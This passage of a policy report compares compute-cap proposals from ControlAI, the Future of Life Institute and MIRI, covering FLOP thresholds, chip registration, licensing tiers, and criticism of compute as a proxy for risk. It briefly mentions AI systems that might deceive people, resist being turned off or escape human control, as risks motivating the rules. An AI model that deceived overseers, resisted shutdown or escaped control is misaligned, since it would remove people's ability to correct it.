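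Miotti also reverses the central trade-off, writing that a threshold set too low could allow AGI to appear outside MAGIC and that one set too high would delay safe development. A lower threshold forbids more training, so the risk of delay comes from setting it too low, and the risk of AGI outside MAGIC comes from setting it too high.

A draft treaty from the same year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), supplied the missing number, setting the Danger Threshold at 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold at 10^24. The lower threshold would have brought quite small training runs under regulation. A run of 10^21 FLOP takes about 700 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost about $1,300 at the price Heim assumed in 2024. It could train a model of about 3 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter.

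The treaty would have required states to prohibit developing, possessing or using any system above the Moratorium Threshold, which would have made GPT-4 illegal. It could have come into force with only two countries. Its members would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, and a future agency could have lifted the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

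Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers mostly train large models in shorter formats. Read literally, the treaty would have counted almost none of that training. If the drafters meant inspectors to count two 16-bit operations as one 32-bit operation, which is the usual conversion, the ban would have begun at 2 × 10^24 operations for a typical run.

The test for work between the two thresholds was also stricter than ControlAI's later wording suggests. Miotti wanted "affirmative evidence" of safety, such as a convincing case that a system could not deceive people on its own initiative, and conceded that experts did not know how to provide it. If regulators had insisted on such evidence, work above the Danger Threshold would effectively have been banned. ControlAI's training licence requires a risk-mitigation plan, which any competent company can write, although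 the separate rule on safety cases could bring back the older standard.

By April 2025, the threshold for a ban had risen from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the threshold for regulation from 10^21 to 10^25. The 2023 treaty would have banned DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but under the later thresholds its developer would not have needed a training licence. The exemption for an international laboratory may remain. *A Narrow Path* proposes a joint research body called GUARD, and one reader of the summary understood the plan to include "a ban on competitors", but Koopmanschap and Barten mention no exception to the 10^27 limit.

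ControlAI's submission and brief do not explain the increase. In 2023, Miotti and Wasil expected dangerous systems to need less compute over time, which is a reason to lower the thresholds. The increase may reflect political realism, since a ban at 10^24 FLOP would have taken popular products off the market, and a licence from 10^25 matched a threshold that European companies already had to track. Capability bans cannot explain the change, because the 2023 treaty already outlawed human-level AI at any amount of compute. The new speed limits make the later plan stricter than a 10^27 FLOP cap alone, but the fastest legal cluster could still do more than a hundred times as much training in a year as the 2023 treaty would have allowed for any model.

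## Future of Life Institute: caps on training compute and on running speed

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed two caps in *Keep the Future Human*, a long essay the institute published in March 2025. One would ban training above 10^27 FLOP, the same ceiling as ControlAI's, and the other would limit how fast a finished AI system may run. He writes that people can still choose not to build AGI and superintelligence. He expects a large AI industry to continue under the caps, with companies making smaller systems better and more specialised.

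The caps are meant to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit would probably not prevent a dangerous AGI unless it were quite low, because compute is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He therefore relies mainly on liability law and a licensing system based on what a model can do to address AGI.

| What the limit covers | Reporting starts above | Prohibited above |
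|---|---|---|
| Total compute behind a model | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Speed of a running AI system | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |

The lower figures are notification thresholds. A developer above either one would report the compute used to train and operate the model, at first through good-faith quarterly estimates. Later, each output would carry a cryptographically verified total of the computation behind everything that contributed to it.

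### The reason for 10^27

Aguirre explains in a footnote that he chose 10^27 because it was more compute than anyone had used to train an AI system at the time. He adds that a larger or smaller number might be justified as researchers learn how capability grows with compute. He gives no reason for 10^20 FLOP/s.

A cap above every existing model has a practical advantage, because governments could impose it without taking any product off the market. By contrast, a ban that ControlAI's leader proposed in 2023 would have outlawed GPT-4. But Aguirre's reason doesn't show that a model just under 10^27 FLOP would be safe. In March 2025 nobody had trained one that large, so there was no experience to judge by. The same reasoning would also justify a higher cap whenever someone trained a larger model.

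Aguirre expects the cap may have to fall. He cites a study which found that the compute needed for the same performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and says a compute limit would not stay useful for long if the most capable systems improved at that rate.

### Why limit running speed

A cap on training still lets a developer get more out of a finished model by using more compute for inference (running the model). The developer can let the model work longer on each problem or connect many models into one system. In the 2023 version of the essay, Aguirre warned that networks that each stayed within the training cap might together form a superhuman system. The 2025 version applies the speed limit to the whole system of connected networks and other software.

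Speed also makes a system harder to supervise. Aguirre gives the example of a chief executive who could not follow what the company was doing because the entire staff worked a hundred times faster than the executive. He argues that superintelligence would be even harder to control, because it would also work in ways people could not understand.

The limit could be strict or lenient, depending on how inspectors measure speed. The essay's *Appendixes* define speed as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the last one. Only computation that could have affected the output counts, so a chatbot service holding a million unrelated conversations would count as a million slow systems. But Aguirre also says that, for a model running at a steady rate, the speed is approximately that of the whole cluster. This approximation is fair if the cluster is working on one problem,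 but not if it is serving separate customers. A company serving customers from 200,000 H100s would be at about twice the cap by the approximation, but each conversation would be millions of times below the cap by the definition.

A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is high even for a single coordinated system. One copy of a model with 100 billion active parameters, producing 50 tokens per second, uses about 10^13 FLOP/s, so ten million copies could work together on one task without exceeding the cap. No human manager could follow the work of ten million assistants, so a cap at this level does little to solve the problem of supervision, though it might still prevent a much larger system.

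Aguirre's speed cap applies to running models, not to training them. A developer could train on a million H100s, which could reach 10^27 FLOP in about a month at 40% utilisation. The developer would then have to stop training, and could not run the finished model as one system across all of those chips at full speed. ControlAI, by contrast, would limit a cluster's speed whatever the cluster was doing.

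### Converting the reporting threshold into chips

Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which he prices at $5 million in total. The H100 figure is right for 16-bit arithmetic. The B200 figure implies that each chip performs 10^16 operations per second, ten times as many as an H100. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2.25 × 10^15 in 16-bit arithmetic, 2.3 times the H100's speed, and at about 9 × 10^15 in 4-bit. Aguirre appears to have used the 16-bit speed for the H100 and the 4-bit speed for the B200.

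| Number format | H100s needed for 10^18 FLOP/s | B200s needed for 10^18 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 1,010 | about 440 |
| 8-bit | about 505 | about 220 |
| 4-bit | no such mode | about 110 |

Operators often run models in the shortest format a chip supports, which could justify the mixture, but the H100 figure should then be about 500. If the rule used 16-bit ratings throughout, 100 B200s would reach less than a quarter of the reporting threshold, and a cluster that reached it would cost about $22 million at Aguirre's price per chip.

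The choice of format affects the hard cap in the same way. Reaching 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 44,000 B200s in 16-bit arithmetic but only about 11,000 in 4-bit. Aguirre wants a standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to write detailed rules for measuring compute, and those rules would have to specify a format.

He also says that a cluster at the reporting speed would take several months to reach the reporting total. At a peak speed of 10^18 FLOP/s, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. At 40% utilisation it would take more than nine months. The two hard caps have the same ratio, so a cluster running at the speed cap would take just as long to reach the cap on total compute.

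### How the numbers changed between versions

The 2023 version of the essay wrote the two caps as N and M, and gave 10^25 FLOP and 10^16 FLOP/s only as illustrations in a footnote. A 2024 version included a worked example with specific figures. Aguirre then raised both caps for *Keep the Future Human*.

| Version | Cap on training compute | Training runs registered above | Cap on running speed |
|---|---|---|---|
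| 2023 | left open | a hundredth of the cap | left open |
| 2024 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP/s |
| 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s |

The training cap rose tenfold between 2024 and 2025. The increase fits Aguirre's reason for the later figure, since the earlier cap of 10^26 FLOP was also above any publicly known model in April 2024. A cap that rises every time developers approach it doesn't restrict them, so the plan depends on governments eventually holding the number fixed.

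The cap on running speed rose ten-thousandfold, and Aguirre doesn't explain why. The old cap equals about ten H100s, slightly more than one standard server, and the new cap equals about 101,000 H100s. In the earlier example of a model producing 50 tokens per second, the largest coordinated system allowed grows from a thousand copies to ten million.

The increase may partly reflect a change in what the cap covers. In 2023 it applied to a single neural network, and a system of many networks needs a larger allowance. The old limit would have been impractical for commercial services if inspectors had measured whole clusters. It was also close to the speed of consumer hardware. Aguirre noted that a top graphics card ran at about a thirtieth of 10^16 FLOP/s and might reach that speed in a decade or so. The new limit is about 300,000 times the speed of the same card.

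### Liability and the safe harbour

Aguirre doubts that regulators can act quickly enough on their own, since the EU's AI Act took effect about three and a half years after it was proposed. He wants legislators to clarify at once who pays when an advanced system causes harm. Under his proposal, building or operating a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable would count as "abnormally dangerous", a legal category that already covers work with explosives.

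The developer would then face strict liability, so it would have to pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Liability would be "joint and several", so every company responsible for the system would be liable, and they would have to divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Courts could order a company to stop training or running a dangerous system. Aguirre hopes these risks would persuade companies not to build AGI until they could make it controllable.

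A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by qualifying for one of several exemptions called safe harbours. The *Appendixes* offer them for systems that are weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe, provided an agency or accredited auditor approves the developer's safety case. Another safe harbour, based only on compute, covers models trained and run below thresholds at least ten times lower than the caps, so no higher than 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for running speed. To qualify, the developer would only have to supply credible estimates of the model's training compute and maximum running speed.

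The compute exemption would spare small developers much work, but it could also cover a dangerous model. DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of 10^26 FLOP. If a later developer used as little compute to build an autonomous, expert-level general system, it could claim the exemption without providing any evidence of how the system behaved. Legislators could choose a stricter figure, because Aguirre says "at least" ten times lower. Such a system would still need a licence once the tiers were in place.

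### The risk tiers

Aguirre's licensing system has five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4. The lower four depend on how many of three properties a system has to a high degree.

| Tier | What puts a system in it | Required before training | Required before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | nothing | nothing |
| RT-1 | strong in one | nothing | possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
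| RT-2 | strong in two | registration | an approved safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | strong in all three | approval of a safety and security plan | a safety case that guarantees bounded risk and meets set specifications |
| RT-4 | above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s | prohibited | prohibited |

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. Strong generality means it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones it was not specifically trained for, and learn new ones. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is a general model. Aguirre counts GPT-4 as general but not intelligent or autonomous, which puts it in RT-1. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes,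 is also in RT-1 because it outperforms people at a single task.

A model can move between tiers without any change in its training compute. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model announced in December 2024, counts as both general and intelligent, so it belongs in RT-2. Aguirre's definition of autonomy includes systems that someone "can easily" adapt to work on their own. If a developer could easily make o3 work on its own by adding a little software, it would belong in RT-3. A regulator would have to judge how easy the adaptation was, which is much harder than counting operations.

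The *Appendixes* apply RT-4 to any model that "also" exceeds a cap, which could mean that the model must be an AGI as well. If so, the ban would not cover a weather model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP. In the main essay, however, Aguirre asks for a hard limit on the compute behind "any AI model output", which would include the weather model.

### How far the institute has adopted the numbers

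*Keep the Future Human* carries a disclaimer that it gives the author's opinions and not the institute's official position, though the two are compatible. The caps also appear in an official Future of Life Institute document, *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), published a month before the essay. It lists the same five tiers and prohibits training above 10^27 FLOP and running above 10^20 FLOP/s. Its wording lacks the essay's ambiguous "also", so the ban clearly applies to narrow models too. It doesn't include Aguirre's reporting thresholds.

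The institute was stricter than Aguirre about AGI. For RT-3 it required a mathematical proof that the system was controllable, including proof that it would never resist being turned off. No developer can prove this about today's large neural networks, and the institute suggested that AI might instead write conventional software that people could verify. Under its rules, a company could train an AGI below 10^27 FLOP with a regulator's approval but probably could not release it.

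The institute had earlier used 10^27 FLOP as a licensing threshold in its *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023), which adapted four safety levels from the AI company Anthropic. According to its table, a model at 10^26 FLOP would need a national authority to approve its safety plan before training, and one at 10^27 would need approval from an international agency. Until that agency existed, the UN Security Council would decide. A smaller model with dangerous enough capabilities would face the same rules. The institute also wanted an immediate pause on any system that did not meet the standards.

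The institute has often left out the numbers when addressing governments and the public. In June 2024 it advised the US Senate to set several thresholds, including one for training compute, any of which would trigger scrutiny of a system. Its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), sent to the White House the month Aguirre's essay appeared, called for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control. It also asked for licences for clusters above "a defined computational threshold", without defining one. The chips would switch themselves off unless an authorised server regularly renewed their licence. The institute presented this mainly as a way to keep American technology from adversaries.

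In October 2025 the institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement mentions no amount of compute. It would keep the ban until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and strong public support for developing superintelligence. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) sets the same two conditions.

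### From an American pause to an international agency

The *Appendixes* give an example of how governments could introduce the caps. In the first step, which covers only training, the US executive branch would ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would go to companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. The government would urge other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift the pause if they refused.

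Within about a year, the United States would require companies to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP and chipmakers to add controls to their hardware and software. A tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, to keep computing. The governor would also receive data on how the chips were being used. Aguirre thinks that software updates could add many of these controls to existing chips, but that lasting security would need new chip designs.

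The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would impose controls at least as strict as the American ones and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries outside the agreement. They could also get technical help managing their AI systems. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, which he describes as more centralised and more reliant on prohibition, but he thinks it would take even more political will and coordination than his own plan.

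In the last stage, the chips would report directly to the agency, and the members would agree on legally binding compute limits. The agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms. It could also raise the cap if that seemed safe, and Aguirre suggests requiring provable guarantees of safety. He sets no timetable for reviews and no formula for how far the cap should fall. Companies that had built models close to the limit would have a strong reason to oppose any reduction.

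## MIRI: a ban above 10^24 FLOP and registration above 16 H100 chips

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the cap that ControlAI and Aguirre propose, and bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, published it with commentary as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt work towards superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses for negotiators to revise.

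The limits depend on whether a model existed before the treaty took effect.

| Compute used in the training run | New model | Model from before the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | prohibited | prohibited |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | needs approval | prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | needs approval | needs approval |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | unrestricted | unrestricted |

Anyone who broke these limits without authorisation would be presumed to be building superintelligence. Other members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the data centre.

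### What the limits count

People could keep using any model finished before the treaty began, whatever its size. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so a ban on using them would not work. The treaty would instead restrict further training of older models, all of which would count as post-training and be limited to 10^23 FLOP. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is enough for about 41 billion more tokens, or 0.3% of the number Meta used to train it.

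Older models become a bigger problem the later the treaty starts. If running an existing model could already cause catastrophic harm, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much more invasive. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Developers have released far stronger models since then.

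The draft also deals with number formats, which Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty handled badly by counting only 32-bit operations. Inspectors would calculate two totals, one in the developer's format and one converted to 16-bit operations, and use the higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one and a 32-bit operation as two, so no format brings the count below that for the same number of 16-bit operations.

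### How a developer gets approval

The developer's government would report any training run above 10^22 FLOP to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert staff, before the run began. The report would include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Staff could examine the data only under supervision, with their access logged. They could reject the run if the developer did not let them see enough.

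Inspectors representing the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, at the site of the run. Either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes. They would check that the code used only techniques on a whitelist kept by the technical body. The whitelist also helps enforce a separate ban on research into better algorithms, because a new method in a training run would be evidence that someone had broken that ban. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices.

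Supervision would continue after approval. The developer would have to give the technical body the finished model, as well as checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) whenever it asked for them. The developer could change the training procedure only in small ways agreed in advance. If the monitors saw worrying abilities or behaviour, the technical body could pause that run, or every run of the same kind, until it judged that work could continue safely.

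This approval procedure is demanding for fairly cheap training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars, so a run at the approval threshold would cost roughly $10,000. A small company in California would need a Chinese official's signature for such a run, and a company in Shenzhen would need an American official's.

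An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was looser. It appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft had the same FLOP and chip limits, but it let a developer go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, a deadline the agency could extend as often as it liked. It had no whitelist and did not require American and Chinese inspectors to agree.

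### The chip rule

The treaty defines a "covered chip cluster" as a group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on the same task. The treaty forbids owners from splitting up or rotating their chips to avoid the rule.

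The draft rates a chip by multiplying its speed by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 scores 15,840 in either 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, because halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. The choice between the two therefore doesn't affect the rating, whereas ControlAI and Aguirre leave open which one their speed limits refer to. Registration applies above the equivalent of 16 H100s, so it covers one server with eight B200s (about 18) but not two standard servers with eight H100s each (exactly 16).

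The score leaves out memory, which also affects what a cluster can train. Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than speed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 paper by their colleague Robi Rahman, recommends thresholds for both.

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they were connected. Countries would update it at least every 90 days. Moving any AI chip would require permission and 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

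Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay in place, with inspectors, cameras and other monitoring equipment on site, while clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally move to a shared site. Their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do. The chips could run existing models or do approved training, but a facility would have to switch its chips off if inspectors could not verify what it was doing.

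The 120-day registration deadline conflicts with a timetable in an appendix, where Scher and colleagues allow two years to register the smallest covered clusters. They expect governments to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100.

### How 16 chips relate to 10^24 FLOP

The chip limit and the FLOP limits are meant to work together. Scher and colleagues assume that someone trains in 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 reaches about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s, at 50% utilisation. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then deliver:

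16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At that speed, the cluster takes this long to reach the approval threshold and the ban:

10^22 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

The table gives the times for other cluster sizes. The row for eight chips and the column for 10^23 FLOP apply the same formula to cases the paper doesn't cover.

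| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP (approval) | Time to 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 11.7 days |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 11.7 days | 117 days |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 8 | 14.6 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |

The owner of 16 unregistered chips could therefore do a week of training that legally required approval, and inspectors might never find out. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think training on that scale probably poses little risk. They rely on the fact that 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP, which MIRI calls unprecedentedly long for a training run.

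The chip limit is much less effective at enforcing the post-training ban. Sixteen chips could perform 10^23 FLOP of post-training on an older model in 73 days, an ordinary length for a training run. A developer could therefore download a powerful model and break the ban without owning a cluster that has to be registered.

The two-year figure also depends on the 8-bit assumption. At the 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision used in most of the earlier examples, 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Newer chips run twice as fast in 4-bit mode as in 8-bit mode, but the treaty's rating does not count the extra speed. If developers could do most of their training in 4-bit arithmetic, a cluster just within the limit would reach 10^24 FLOP in one year at 50% utilisation.

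### Reasons for the figures

MIRI proposes limiting compute because testing a model's abilities requires a finished model, which might already be impossible to contain. It wants the limit to allow the most capable models possible without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk, but admits that nobody knows where that limit is.

Developers can use scaling laws to estimate how well a larger model will predict text, but someone would still have to work out what that implies about abilities such as carrying out AI research. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both were improving quickly when MIRI's team wrote in November 2025. MIRI thinks better forecasts might be possible once a treaty stopped that progress.

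MIRI says its thresholds are a gamble until then. The ban at 10^24 FLOP assumes that nobody could build superintelligence with that much compute and the methods available when the treaty began. The approval threshold is a second bet, that methods invented illegally after that date would not make 10^22 FLOP enough to build it.

The team chose low figures because it considers setting them too high far worse than setting them too low. It compares AI developers to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead and ought to brake hard. It also saw signs that the danger might be close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

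This argument supports a low limit, but it doesn't favor 10^24 FLOP over 10^23. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 by comparison with existing models. It is slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP), a model they considered near the state of the art in August 2025. They expected models below the limit to be safe with the algorithms of the time. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24) are also just above the limit.

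MIRI left the gap partly to allow for progress before the treaty starts, which it imagined happening one to two years later. It cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. After one year at that rate, a 10^24 FLOP run would match a 3 × 10^24 run with the old methods and produce a model about as good as DeepSeek-V3. After two years, it would match a 9 × 10^24 run, which is more compute than any of the three models used. MIRI suspected that the real rate was much faster. A year has now passed, so much of the gap would already be gone at the start of a treaty signed today.

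MIRI also considered the stricter aim of stopping anyone from ever training a model better than those that already existed. Someone worried about job losses might want that, since even a modest improvement could put people out of work. MIRI's own aim is to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI. It sets the limit below the frontier only because it does not know how far above the frontier the danger begins.

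The lower limits are meant to spare ordinary users. A training run of 10^22 FLOP takes a week on hardware that cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed that limit by accident. Scher and colleagues also say that models trained at that scale had so far appeared harmless. Very few individuals own 16 H100s, and a few old games consoles would not reach the chip limit.

A lower chip limit would leave less room for secret training, but small clusters are harder to find. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips. Higher FLOP limits would be easier to enforce too, because a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than a 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000. The MIRI team gave this consideration little weight.

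### Treaty precedents

Scher and colleagues cite earlier arms treaties to show that governments can agree on numerical limits. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to conduct underground tests of nuclear weapons with yields above 150 kilotons. The cap made it harder to develop larger warheads. Scher and colleagues see a parallel in AI, where more capable and hazardous models have generally needed larger training runs. They hope that a cap on training would also stop a developer from crossing a dangerous level by accident, a risk that nuclear tests did not pose in the same way.

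MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. The treaty capped the size of warships and required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of them. The signatories also exchanged lists of their largest ships, much as members of MIRI's coalition would register their chips.

Neither case matches the draft closely. The naval powers destroyed ships, but MIRI would let everyone keep the models they had, so the country that was ahead when the treaty began could keep its lead. The test ban shows how much a numerical cap depends on measurement. The two governments signed it in 1974 but did not ratify it until 1990, after a long dispute over how to verify the size of a test. Scher and colleagues say that precedents show that such rules are politically and practically feasible but do not guarantee that they would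 work for AI.

### Exemptions and changes to the limits

The technical body could exempt some work, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exempt project could train above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or could expect approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24. The body's Director-General would decide which other activities were safe enough to exempt. Narrow systems would not be exempt automatically. A weather agency that wanted to train a very large forecasting model, for example, would have to apply for an exemption, which either the United States or China could veto.

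Those two countries would be the first members of the Executive Council, which oversees the technical body. The Director-General would normally propose a new FLOP or chip limit, and each council member could veto it. If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the chip limit or the boundaries of banned research. An emergency change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

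The technical body could test models trained under the treaty and track how capable a given amount of compute made them, to see whether the limits needed changing. The members would also hold a review conference every three years, whereas ControlAI and Aguirre set no timetable.

Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects the rules against pressure to relax them. The requirement would also make the rules hard to tighten. If a new training method made training with 10^24 FLOP dangerous, the Director-General could cut the limit immediately, but either the United States or China could restore the old one a month later by withholding its approval. In the earlier draft, a majority of a 15-member council could have kept the cut in place.

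MIRI has not changed the numbers since it published them. Its *Summary* of May 2026 repeats all three FLOP thresholds and the limit of 16 chips, which it compares to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues' conference version of July 2026 leaves the ban, the approval threshold and the chip limit unchanged. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) still describes the FLOP thresholds as the core of the proposal.

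### Is 16 chips too many or too few?

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a lower limit in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a supplement to their book. They suggest making it illegal for an individual to own more than "(say) eight" unmonitored H100s, though they do not derive the number. They argue that a limit that is too low would hold up a few people with interesting projects, while one that is too high would kill everyone, so humanity should not try to find out exactly how large a data centre can safely be. Few people would be affected, because nine H100s would cost at least $270,000. Transformer's *Book Review* nevertheless called the book's remedies draconian.

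A footnote to the draft treaty on the book's website acknowledges that 16 chips is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe, but says the higher figure is probably still safe "for some time yet". Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to come down to eight. The largest unregistered cluster would then be a single standard H100 server, and the time needed to reach 10^24 FLOP would double from two years to four.

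One reader of the announcement thought the 16-chip threshold seemed a bit too low. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to match one, far longer than any ban was likely to last. Those runs had not caused a catastrophe, so the reader thought the treaty should allow less powerful ones. The reader proposed a limit of about 64 H100s. Even if algorithms became ten times more efficient, that many chips would need about 50 years to produce a model as good as the frontier models of the time.

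A member of MIRI's team replied that MIRI and the reader were using different compute totals. MIRI wants to keep unregistered clusters from reaching 10^24 FLOP, which is 1/500 of the training run in the reader's example. The team member also recommended assuming 8-bit training, which cuts the training time from 1,981 years to about 1,000.

The reader is right that the limit is very cautious by the standard of 2025's frontier models, but allows too little for better algorithms over 50 years. At the threefold annual rate that MIRI cites, algorithms improve tenfold in a little over two years, so the larger limit would stay safe for 50 years only if the treaty's research ban worked. The larger limit would also undermine the ban on training. On MIRI's assumptions, 64 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, so a limit of that size would make sense only if governments also allowed larger training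 runs.

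## The case against a fixed number

A ban at a fixed FLOP figure can allow a dangerous model that took little compute to train, or forbid a harmless one that took a lot. Most published criticism concerns dangerous models below the cap, which is a reason to lower the cap or add other rules. Harmless models above the cap are a reason not to have one at all, because adding rules doesn't help a developer whose model is already illegal.

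### Compute as a proxy for risk

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, wrote the best-known criticism of compute thresholds, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Scaling laws do not reliably predict which abilities a model will gain at a given size. Better data, fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning can also make a model much more capable with little extra training compute.

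Hooker's evidence included small models that had overtaken large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, outperformed the seven-month-old Falcon 180B despite having about 4% as many parameters. The gap in compute was narrower, because Meta used far more data. By the usual formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the Llama model about 7 × 10^23, roughly a fifth as much. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's figure, would have stopped Falcon 180B but allowed the better-performing Llama model.

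Two months after Hooker's paper, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), many people had expected OpenAI's next leading model to use far more training compute than GPT-4. Much of o1's strength in mathematics and coding came instead from reinforcement learning and from the time it spent on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models in the same subjects and almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

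Counting post-training compute doesn't solve the problem, because a developer can change what a model is able to do while adding relatively little to its FLOP total. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute on post-training to improve its reasoning, which is only a quarter of the amount used for pre-training.

Other evidence supports using compute as a measure. Erben and colleagues show that, across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting text. The compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, because developers mostly used efficiency gains to build larger models instead of cutting their spending. By late 2025, the largest runs used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. Hooker was right that a given number of FLOP doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger, but compute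 still helps to identify the strongest models of a particular year.

Supporters of caps accept much of this. MIRI would also ban research into better algorithms, so that a given amount of compute would produce roughly the same capability as when the treaty began. PauseAI and ControlAI add conditions based on what a model can do. Better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, which is a reason to lower a cap over time rather than abolish it.

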